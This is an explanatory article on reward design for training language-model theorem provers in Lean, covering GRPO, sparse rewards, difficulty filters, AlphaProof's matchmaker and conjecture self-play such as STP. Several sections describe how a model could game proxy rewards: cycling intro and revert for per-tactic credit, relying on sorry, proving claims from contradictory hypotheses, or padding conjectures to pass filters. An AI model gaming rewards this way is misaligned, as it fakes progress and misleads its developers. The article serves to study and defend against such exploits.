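# Designing rewards for theorem-proving AI beyond "the proof passed"

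## What a proof assistant checks and why a pass-or-fail reward is hard to learn from

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find mathematical proofs. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) calls Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the first AI program. In most current systems, a large language model writes the proof and a proof assistant checks it. A proof assistant is software for writing statements and proofs as code, so that a machine can check every step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the common ones, and much of the recent work on training provers uses Lean.

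Machine checking matters for training because ordinary mathematical text gives a model little to learn from at the advanced level. Yang and colleagues give two reasons: worked examples of research mathematics are scarce, and even specialists find it hard to tell whether a long proof is right. A proof assistant such as Lean can do this checking, so a developer can let a model attempt many proofs, have Lean accept or reject each one, and adjust the model to make accepted attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and its simplest form uses an outcome reward: 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof, 0 if not.

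On a hard theorem, though, the outcome reward is almost always 0, so researchers have also tried rewarding other things, such as parts of a proof, repaired errors or lemmas that later proofs can use. Looking at a proof first makes it easier to see what researchers can measure and what can go wrong.

### One theorem, tactic by tactic

The theorem below, adapted from the *Tactics* chapter of a Lean tutorial, states that if *a* and *b* both hold, then "*a* and (*b* and *a*)" holds.

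```
theorem demo (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, `a` and `b`, and two hypotheses, `ha` (a proof of `a`) and `hb` (a proof of `b`). The claim stands after the last lone colon. Each line after `by` is a tactic, a command that changes the current goals or closes one. The proof state at any point consists of the goals still open and the hypotheses available for each. Here both hypotheses stay available throughout, so only the goals change:

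| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `a ∧ b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `a` and, separately, `b ∧ a` |
| `exact ha` | `b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `b` and, separately, `a` |
| `exact hb` | `a` |
| `exact ha` | none |

The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of "X and Y". Lean applies it backwards, which splits the goal "X and Y" into two subgoals, X and Y. In longer proofs, the author often proves an intermediate claim separately, as a named lemma.

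Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, which closes any goal. It lets users sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later. According to Lean's documentation, the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything, so a proof that depends on it does not establish the theorem. Lean flags `sorry` with a warning rather than an error, so a program that computes rewards has to check for it.

### What the elaborator reports and what the kernel guarantees

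Tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof itself is an expression in Lean's core language. For the theorem above, that expression is `⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩`, which pairs a proof of `a` with a pair containing proofs of `b` and `a`. Two parts of Lean turn tactics into an accepted proof.

The elaborator, the larger part, runs the tactics and translates what the author wrote into the core language. As it does so, according to Lean's language reference, it logs errors and warnings and records the proof state at each point in the source in a side table called the info trees. The kernel, a small program, checks that the finished expression obeys the rules of the logic. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, so people can check one against another.

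Because the kernel checks the result, nobody has to trust the tactics. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, not a false theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* likewise explains that the kernel is kept small so that readers can trust a proof without trusting the code of Lean's more elaborate features.

Nearly all the detailed information a reward could use comes from the elaborator, but only the kernel guarantees that a proof is correct, and only once the proof is finished. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, call a tactic that raises no error "locally sound", meaning that proofs of the remaining goals would yield a proof of the original one, though such proofs may not exist.

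Lean accepts some tactics that make a proof impossible to finish. In an example from Lean's tutorial, the goal 2 + 3 = 5 has a one-line proof, but the tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number. This leaves the goal 2 + x = 5, which cannot be proved because it is false for almost every x. Lean also accepts tactics that undo each other. `intro` moves a variable from the goal into the hypotheses and `revert` moves it back, so a prover could alternate between the two indefinitely.

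The kernel's guarantee covers only the statement as written, relative to whatever axioms the proof uses, and that statement may not be the intended one. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prover found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture because the formalization omitted a hypothesis. The kernel is also software, and Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug, which is one that could let a false proof through. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the category that calls for protection against deliberate deception. Passing the final check by a trick is therefore possible but hard, and it takes much more than a run of accepted tactics.

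### Whole proofs and single steps

Most provers based on language models have worked in one of two ways. A whole-proof prover reads the statement and writes the entire proof, which Lean then checks. A stepwise prover reads the current proof state and proposes one tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state, and a search procedure selects which of the many partial proofs to extend next.

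Stepwise search gets feedback from Lean throughout the proof, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Leanabell-Prover* that one such system used a search budget of more than 2 million. Writing whole proofs takes a predictable amount of computation and lets the model plan in ordinary language, but Lean gives no feedback until the proof is complete. Neither approach is clearly better in the results that Kim and Yun collect. On one test set, the best whole-proof model solves 59.2% of problems with 64 attempts at each, about the same as a stepwise prover with a far larger search budget (58.5%). On another, a tree-search system leads with 21.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best whole-proof model.

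One of the newest systems is h1, a prover by Moalla and colleagues. A general-purpose language model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and open goals after every edit, and continues until an external checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

### The training loop and GRPO

The most common algorithm for training whole-proof models on Lean's verdicts is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each theorem the current model writes a group of G proofs. Lean checks them all, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then receives an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

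$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. An attempt that beats the group's average gets a positive advantage, and the update makes its tokens (the word fragments a model writes) more likely. A below-average attempt gets a negative one. To stop any single update from going too far, GRPO compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the token contributes

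$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so for a successful attempt there is nothing more to gain once a token has become 20% more likely. They sample 32 proofs per theorem, for 32 theorems at a time.

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful proof gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. This sensibly gives a success more weight when it is rarer.

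However, every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a proof of forty tactics fails at the last one, the update discourages the thirty-nine good tactics as much as the bad one.

### How often the reward teaches nothing

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

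If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a whole group fails is (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 1% and eight attempts, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%:

| Success rate per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 32 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |

At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 proofs, to get one group that contains a success. Larger groups help only in proportion to the number of extra proofs they require. Expert iteration, the older method of training on accepted proofs, has the same problem, because it has nothing to train on when every proof fails. A theorem that the model proves every time also gives advantages of 0.

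Penalizing failed proofs does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues give a negative reward to proofs with errors, but when every proof in a group fails, all receive the same penalty and their advantages are still 0. The penalty has no effect in a mixed group either, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any two reward values, as long as success gets the higher one.

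Sparse rewards may partly explain why early results were modest. Zhang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by only 1.8 percentage points over the version trained on example proofs alone. They then achieved larger gains with similar models, but they also added new training data, so the reward cannot account for all of the improvement.

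### The price of a richer signal

An auxiliary reward is any term that a designer adds to the outcome reward. Some are bonuses on success, which a model can collect only when Lean accepts its proof. A bonus for short proofs is one example. Such bonuses can still be a bad idea, and they do nothing for a group in which every attempt has failed.

A reward can distinguish one failed attempt from another only if it can give credit without an accepted proof. Rewards that address sparsity directly therefore let a model earn credit without proving anything. For example, if a model earns a point for each tactic that Lean runs without an error, it can collect points by alternating `intro` and `revert`, which undo each other.

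GRPO can make the problem worse than the size of the reward suggests. If one of eight failed attempts earns a partial credit of 0.05 and the rest earn 0, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is about 2.65. A complete proof in its place would have received exactly the same advantage, even if the designer meant the 0.05 as a small hint. One way to avoid this is to keep the extra term outside the division, as Kim and Yun do with their scores for tactics.

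Every richer signal therefore raises the question of whether a model can earn it without proving more theorems. If it can, the reward is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and an increase in reward during training is weak evidence of progress by itself. The number of theorems proved on a separate test set is better evidence.

### Test sets and the provers of late 2026

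Three test sets recur in this research. miniF2F consists mostly of high-school competition problems, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). ProofNet contains exercises from undergraduate textbooks. PutnamBench has 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate competition in North America. Papers usually report results as pass@k, the share of problems a prover solves in at least one of k attempts.

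Progress on these benchmarks has been fast. In July 2024 Tsoukalas (2024), announcing PutnamBench on a Lean forum, reported that the methods tested had solved 1 of the 640 Lean problems it then contained. By 25 August 2026 Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the end of September that lists five systems with full marks. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670, which they describe as every solvable problem, so they presumably regard the other two as unprovable as written. They leave out miniF2F because modern models solve nearly all of it.

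With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. Provers have also moved on to open research questions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Lean can also check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

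Even the best systems still solve few hard problems. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open targets and settled eight. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours of active work and ran to as many as 7,124 lines of proof, and an outcome reward would reduce each of them to a single 1. Rewards are now sparse on harder theorems than before, and each attempt at those theorems takes far more work.

Most published comparisons of rewards use models much weaker than the strongest systems. Every prover in Kim and Yun's results table has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as do both models that Zhang and colleagues start from. Their best scores on miniF2F are just under 60%. The strongest systems are general-purpose models in a loop with Lean, and the h1 experiments vary the loop and the model, not the rewards used in training. A reward that raises a 7-billion-parameter prover's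 score by two points might add nothing to a model that already solves those problems. It might also be easier to exploit, since a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in it.

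## Choosing problems by difficulty and training on the proofs that pass

The most cautious response to a sparse reward is to keep it unchanged and adjust only which theorems the model attempts, how many attempts each one gets, and which accepted proofs to train on. The model is rewarded only when Lean accepts a proof, so it can't exploit partial credit for failed attempts. But the choice of problems can still distort what the model learns.

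### Expert iteration

The simplest method of this type is expert iteration. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied it to a stepwise Lean prover at OpenAI and set the pattern that later provers follow. They credit the idea itself to earlier work on board games. The method needs a set of theorem statements, without proofs, and a base model that has learned from human-written proofs. Each round then goes as follows:

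1. The current model attempts every statement a fixed number of times.
2. Lean checks the attempts, and the training program throws away the failures.
3. The program pools the accepted proofs from all rounds so far, removes duplicate steps and adds the human-written proofs.
4. Training starts again from the base model on this pool. The result becomes the current model for the next round.

Polu and colleagues also train the model to estimate how long the rest of a proof will be, and this estimate guides the search. Its negative examples are goals that a successful search visited but never proved, while searches that find no proof contribute no training data.

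Expert iteration is closely related to reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes proof y for theorem x, let R(x, y) be the outcome reward, and let p(x) be the model's success rate on the theorem. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model to raise p(x), is

$$\nabla p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

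Failed attempts have R = 0, so they add nothing to the policy gradient. This leaves ordinary training on the accepted proofs, so a first small step of expert iteration from the current model is a policy-gradient step. After that, expert iteration differs from policy gradient because it takes many steps on the same proofs and, in this version, restarts from the base model each round.

Removing duplicates also changes how much each theorem counts in training. If every accepted proof is kept, a theorem that the model proves half the time supplies fifty times as many proofs as one that it proves 1% of the time. Keeping one random accepted proof per solved theorem follows the gradient of log p(x) instead, which is based on proportional improvement and so gives hard theorems more weight. Unlike expert iteration, which ignores failed attempts, GRPO makes them less likely when their group also contains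 successes.

### The first statement curriculum

A game-playing program can practise against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Theorem proving has no equivalent, so a prover can get stuck on a theorem far beyond its ability. Polu and colleagues proposed supplying statements of widely varying difficulty and using expert iteration, in which training on the proofs from one round makes slightly harder theorems reachable in the next.

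They tested this on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, built by composing well-known ones to a depth of up to six. The model saw 100 example proofs, all at depth one. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at depth six. A control that kept sampling from the starting model without training between rounds proved none. Six is a small number, but the control makes it hard to attribute the result to extra attempts.

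On about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the number proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476 between the first and ninth models. By then the model's own output made up more than 90% of its training data. Mathlib contains few competition-style exercises, so the team also formalized 327 by hand, mostly from problem-solving textbooks. The model ended up proving 100 of these, and its score on the miniF2F test set improved:

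| Statements used for expert iteration | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Mathlib | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 29.6% | 36.6% |

On held-out Mathlib theorems, the order was reversed. The model trained only on Mathlib reached 62.6% at pass@1 and the one trained on the fuller set reached 61.7%, both up from 56.3%. Adding competition problems seems to have shifted some of the model's ability towards competitions. The full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100 graphics processor.

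### Why mid-range success rates teach the most

GRPO learns from the contrast between accepted and rejected attempts at the same theorem. If a model proves a theorem with probability p, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a theorem the model proves in half its attempts, and about 2% for one it proves in 1% or 99% of them. A group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs, so on average 14 pairs have different outcomes at a 50% success rate, compared with about half a pair at 1% or 99%.

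If training raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount, p rises by that amount times the same quantity, p(1 − p). A log-odds increase of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the success rate on the 50% theorem and only 0.1 points on the 1% theorem.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this preference but doesn't remove it. In a group of eight with four successes, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8, compared with 5.3 in a group with one success. Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75.

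This analysis covers only progress on the theorem itself. The first proof of a theorem that the model proves in 1% of attempts may contain a technique that helps with many others, and p(1 − p) doesn't include that benefit.

### Difficulty filters in practice

Developers usually apply the idea as a filter, running the model several times on each candidate statement and keeping those with a middling number of successes. Zhang and colleagues kept statements that their model proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same team, kept those with success rates between 1/8 and 1/2. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept only problems with 1 to 5 successes in 8 attempts.

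The variance formula is symmetric, so a model should learn as much from a theorem it proves 75% of the time as from one it proves 25% of the time. The filters still favour the harder theorem. A likely reason is that, with training, the model soon proves the easier one every time and then learns nothing more from it.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a theorem's success rate. The filter discards about 34% of theorems with a true rate of 1/8, because each has a 0.875⁸ chance of failing all eight attempts. A theorem with a true rate of 5% passes the lower limit about a third of the time. The estimate also goes out of date as the model improves, unless the developer repeats the measurement during training.

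A bigger problem is how little the filter may leave. Ji and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter provers. For the weaker one, a version of Kimina-Prover, 3,800 statements passed the filter. For the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, only 1,700 did. Plain reinforcement learning on these sets raised the weaker model's miniF2F score from 63.1% to 65.5% at 32 attempts and left the stronger one's at 75.6%. (Training the models to repair failed proofs as well did somewhat better.)

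Ji and colleagues explain that collections of very hard problems are small, and that dropping problems the model always or never solves makes them smaller. They also suggest that earlier reinforcement learning had already brought out most of what the DeepSeek model could do. Either explanation fits, but two models are too few to choose between them.

Leang and colleagues also report only modest gains from reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that their earlier training, on Lean-checked proofs ordered from easy to hard, had already worked well. That may be right, but a shortage of useful problems would also limit the gains.

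Some systems avoid trial runs by judging difficulty by the length of an existing proof. LeanAgent, a training method in *LeanDojo-v2* (2026), a software library for building Lean provers, rates theorems with the shortest third of proofs as easy and those with the longest third as hard. It then trains on whole collections of Lean code in order, starting with those that contain the most easy theorems. This takes little compute, but it only works for theorems that already have a proof, and one line that calls an obscure lemma may be harder for a model to find than twenty routine steps. Success rates are not enough on their own either. Zhang and colleagues compared results across types of problem and concluded that the competition level of the statements and their spread across areas of mathematics also matter.

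### How AlphaProof divides its attempts

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision, usually once. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's stepwise prover, revises its priorities throughout training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, several versions of each. A program called the matchmaker then hands out attempts, asking the prover to prove the statement half the time and to disprove it the other half. It weights each statement by its recent history:

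| Recent history of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, attempted fewer than 8 times, or sometimes solved | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker also sets how long each search may run. In Hubert and colleagues' published settings, a statement starts with 250 search steps (simulations) and gets 17% more for each recent failure, up to 16,000. After eight failures it gets about 880 steps. An unsolved statement therefore comes up less often but gets a longer search when it does. It can also return to full weight once the model improves, whereas a one-off filter would have removed it permanently.

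The learning step resembles expert iteration. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains the model to predict the tactics in the proofs and disproofs it has found, mixed with 10% human-written examples from Mathlib. During training, the share of undecided statements fell steadily and scores on separate test sets rose. Those scores reflect the whole system, including its tree search and about 80,000 days of computation on Google's TPU chips, so they don't isolate the matchmaker's contribution.

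The 2026 successor, AlphaProof Nexus, relies less on a purpose-trained prover. It solved the nine Erdős problems reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues. According to The Decoder, the simplest of its four versions runs a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop with Lean's error messages, and another calls AlphaProof to fill in missing parts of a proof. That version therefore still uses a prover trained on selected problems.

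### How selection can distort training

Because the kernel checks every proof, bad selection can at worst train the model on valid proofs of the wrong statements. Usually these statements are too easy. If a model makes one attempt at each of 1,000 theorems that it proves 90% of the time and 1,000 that it proves 1% of the time, it collects about 900 easy proofs and 10 hard ones. Removing duplicates helps, as does giving very little weight to statements the model has mastered, as AlphaProof does.

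Selection also makes the training reward hard to interpret, because its average depends on which problems are in the pool. When Ji and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model, with repair included, its rewards rose and it fully solved more and more of its training problems. But on ProverBench, a separate set of 325 problems, it scored 47.8% with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 49.0% before this training.

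Flawed statements are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues found that only 49% of their translator's Lean statements captured the original ordinary-language problem faithfully and completely. Hubert and colleagues' translator got 60% right on a sample of 50 IMO problems. A false statement does little harm under a filter, since its success rate is 0. A statement with contradictory hypotheses does more harm. If it assumes both x > 3 and x < 2, the model can prove any claim about x from the contradiction. If a third of the model's attempts succeed this way, the filter will classify the statement as ideal practice.

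Leang and colleagues translate each formal statement back into ordinary language and discard it if the result doesn't match the source. Hubert and colleagues keep the flawed statements, reasoning that each is still a valid formal problem to prove or disprove. AlphaProof's rising test scores suggest that the flawed statements did little harm to its training, but it could also disprove false statements and retire them, which most provers in this research are not set up to do.

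Leang and colleagues also relax the rule of training only on proofs that pass. In a final stage, they train on proofs that Lean has not checked, requiring only that each one refers to the right statement, because checking about two million would take too much compute. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, so roughly one in eight of these proofs is wrong. The finished 4-billion-parameter model still scored 86.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem.

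The last distortion is a loss of variety. Suppose a model writes a standard proof of some theorem in 20% of attempts and an unusual one in 1%. In 32 attempts, it will produce about six copies of the standard proof but has only a 28% chance of producing the unusual one. Training on the proofs that pass makes the standard proof even more common. That raises pass@1, but if harder theorems need the unusual technique, pass@k at large k can stop improving or drop.

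In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem but worse with several hundred. Training had usually made the most likely correct proofs more probable, but had almost never done so for the rarest.

That matters because multiplying a success rate of 1/512 by 1.2 adds only 0.04 percentage points to pass@1 but nearly 7 points to pass@512. The same relative improvement at a success rate of 1/2 adds 10 points to pass@1 and nothing to pass@512.

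Their remedy is a small change to the reward for accepted proofs. They rank the G attempts in a group from the most probable (rank 0) to the least, and set

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

An accepted proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it was the most likely attempt in its group and nearly 1 if it was the least likely. A failed proof gets 0. Because each attempt is ranked against the others in its group, the model can't raise its average reward by making all its proofs equally unlikely.

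With this reward, pass@k improved at large k, but pass@1 and pass@2 fell slightly. In one pass through the training theorems, the best version solved 8,065, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO. Much of that difference came from other settings, since a version with the same settings but without the new reward solved 8,008. The reward accounts for about 57 theorems.

The loss at large k is not inevitable. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning started from the same model that He and colleagues used, and on miniF2F its advantage over that model hardly shrank, from 1.8 points at 32 attempts to 1.6 at 3,200. Polu and colleagues' expert iteration on Mathlib also raised pass@1 by 6.3 points and pass@64 by 3.8 on held-out theorems. He and colleagues tested on only 200 theorems, so each one counts for half a point, and they chose them from statements that earlier provers had already solved. With hundreds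 of attempts, the original model may have left little room for improvement, so losing a handful of theorems could put the trained model behind.

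## Rewarding a model for proposing useful practice theorems

A prover learns less and less from a fixed collection of theorems once it has proved the ones within reach. Partway through one training run in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), the model made 2.5 million attempts to prove about 79,000 statements that it had not yet proved, and the proof assistant accepted 131 of the attempts. Many of the remaining statements may be impossible to prove. Dong and Ma checked 20 from another run by hand and judged 13 unprovable as written.

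One option is to have a model write new statements for the prover to practice on. In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020), Wang and Deng trained a network to produce theorems together with their proofs, as practice for a prover in the formal language Metamath. Later systems pair the prover with a proposer, or conjecturer, which writes statements without proofs and earns a reward that depends on how the prover does on them.

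The prover's reward doesn't change, so it still has to produce proofs that the kernel accepts. The proposer's reward is a proxy. The designer wants practice theorems that help the prover with other theorems, but the easiest thing to measure is how often the prover proves the practice theorems themselves.

### Minimo: conjectures from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a small version of this loop. It starts with an untrained language model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The same model proposes statements and guides the search for proofs.

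In each round of Minimo, the model writes 200 conjectures under constraints that guarantee well-formed statements, and a tree search tries to prove them. Minimo measures a proved conjecture's difficulty by how improbable its proof is under the current model. It labels the 10% with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable "trivial" and the others "easy". The model trains on the labelled conjectures so that it can try to generate hard ones in the next round.

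At first the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also collect true statements that failed searches prove along the way. For instance, a failed search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a new training example. Without this step, the proposer drifted to easy conjectures in all three domains. The model trained with this step also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game, none of which it had trained on.

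The conjectures became harder, but mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\ \text{then } e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$$

Here *e* is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing and the conclusion restates the hypothesis. The proof took nine steps. Poesia and colleagues blame the fixed library. Because Minimo can't save a result as a lemma and build on it, they say, it gets longer proofs mainly by proposing longer statements.

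### How STP proposes and selects statements

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) applies the idea to Lean and Isabelle with a pretrained model in both roles. Dong and Ma first use human-written libraries to teach the model to conjecture. They find pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma, then train the model to write the second theorem given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof.

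Self-play then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks theorems that the model has already proved and extracts the lemmas used in the proofs. Each prompt contains one theorem (the seed), its proof and one lemma. No lemma may appear in more than 10% of the prompts. Some prompts contain a trivial lemma instead, which leaves the model free to choose a direction.
2. The model writes conjectures. The program keeps a random selection, no larger than the number of unproved statements in the original dataset, so conjectures never take more than half the proof attempts.
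3. The model writes 32 proofs for each conjecture and each unproved statement, and the proof assistant checks them.
4. The prover trains on accepted proofs. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that survive the filters below.

| Filter | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Between 1 and 8 of the 32 proofs pass | Remove easy, false and unreachable statements |
| Lemma use | An accepted proof uses the lemma from the prompt | Keep conjectures related to the seed |
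| Elegancy | Divide the length of the shortest accepted proof by the length of the statement, then drop the lowest 20% | Remove long statements with short proofs |
| Re-weighting | Give more weight to conjectures that resemble unproved statements in the dataset | Keep a spread of topics |

Dong and Ma added the re-weighting after most conjectures in early runs became exercises in algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. For each unproved statement, the program finds the conjecture whose internal representation in the model is most similar to the statement's and raises that conjecture's weight, up to a cap.

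Training only on the surviving conjectures works like a weighted 0/1 reward for the conjecturer. A conjecture that the prover proves in 10% of attempts has about a 96% chance of landing in the rewarded range. The chance is 28% at a success rate of 1%, and below 1% at a success rate of 50%. The set of rewarded conjectures also changes, because a conjecture stops counting once the prover learns to prove it reliably.

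### What STP's experiments show

The main Lean run produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of statements translated from ordinary mathematical language. The previous best result was 13.2%, from a different system that used expert iteration. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from their own starting model, with about the same number of proofs per round, and STP did much better than that too. On miniF2F, with 128 attempts per problem, the final model scored 61.2% and the starting model 50.4%.

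In one of their analyses, the extra training signal comes from conjectures the prover could prove. At the checkpoint where only 131 of 2.5 million proofs of dataset statements passed, the prover found a proof for at least 47% of the conjectures. This shows that many of the conjectures were provable, which the filters select for, but not that they were useful.

After self-play, Dong and Ma retrained the base model on the proofs that self-play had found. When they left out the proofs of conjectures, the miniF2F score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% and the ProofNet score from 19.5% to 17.4%. Both tests consist of problems that people wrote, so the model learned something from the conjectures that carried over to them.

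No published ablation removes just one filter, so the gains can't be credited specifically to the lemma rule, the elegancy score or the re-weighting. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a paper on another conjecture generator, still lists a narrowing of topics among STP's problems, though it may only be repeating what Dong and Ma reported about their early runs.

### True, hard and not worth proving

When the prover succeeds, the kernel certifies that the conjecture is true. The pass rate measures how hard it is for the current prover. A conjecture can be both true and hard for that prover and still be poor practice.

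The simplest way to bring easy statements into STP's range is padding. Suppose the prover can prove each of seven unrelated facts in 80% of attempts. If the proposer joins them with "and", the prover must prove all seven at once, and its success rate drops to 0.8⁷, or 21%. The combined statement falls inside the range but contains no new idea. The elegancy filter may not remove it, since each added fact lengthens both the proof and the statement.

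One of the sample conjectures in Dong and Ma's appendix has this flavour. It assumes that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to 1, and half of it claims that

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ge\frac34$$

All three terms equal 1, so the left side is always 3. (The appendix gives this as an example of the output format, so it may never have earned a reward.)

Other statements are odd rather than padded. A conjecture from STP's last round says that the remainder of *xⁿ* − 1 on division by *x* − 1 is at most 1, though it is always 0. Dong and Ma concede that this conjecture is unlikely to appear in any dataset, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. That is possible, and it is hard to tell from a statement alone whether practising it is a waste.

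Statements with contradictory hypotheses can pass a difficulty filter, and they are a greater risk here than in a fixed dataset because the proposer can learn to write more of them. The proposer can also easily pass the filter with near-copies, since a renamed version of a theorem that the prover proves 15% of the time will also have a pass rate of about 15%. In Isabelle, STP discards a conjecture if a built-in tool finds it equivalent to its seed, but Dong and Ma describe no such check for Lean.

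### Proposers that gain when the prover fails

In STP the two roles cooperate, because the conjecturer gets nothing unless the prover sometimes succeeds. An adversarial proposer is instead rewarded when the prover fails. *CompassPlay* (2026), which presents a self-play method for coding and Lean, cites two 2025 papers that use adversarial proposers with language models more generally, *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* and *Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training*. In theorem proving, rewarding the proposer only for the prover's failures would be useless, because its best strategy would be to propose false statements.

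A common compromise pays 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed, but pays nothing if all the attempts fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the prover makes *k* attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^k$$

The first term favours hard statements, and the second subtracts the cases where the prover finds no proof. The expected reward peaks at a success rate of about 26% with 8 attempts and about 11% with 32. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the proposed theorems become, even if the designer chose it only to save computation.

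This reward still depends on difficulty alone. SGS, a 2026 system from a team including Dong and Ma, multiplies 1 − *s* by a language model's score for the conjecture. That could penalize padding, which the success rate doesn't reveal, but it also gives the proposer a second model to exploit.

### Rewarding the effect on the prover

The most direct reward for a practice problem is the improvement it causes in the solver. SOAR, a 2026 method by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy on reference problems and rewards the proposer by the gain in accuracy. This takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR for coding, and each step needed 16 short training runs and produced at most four different scores for 256 problems.

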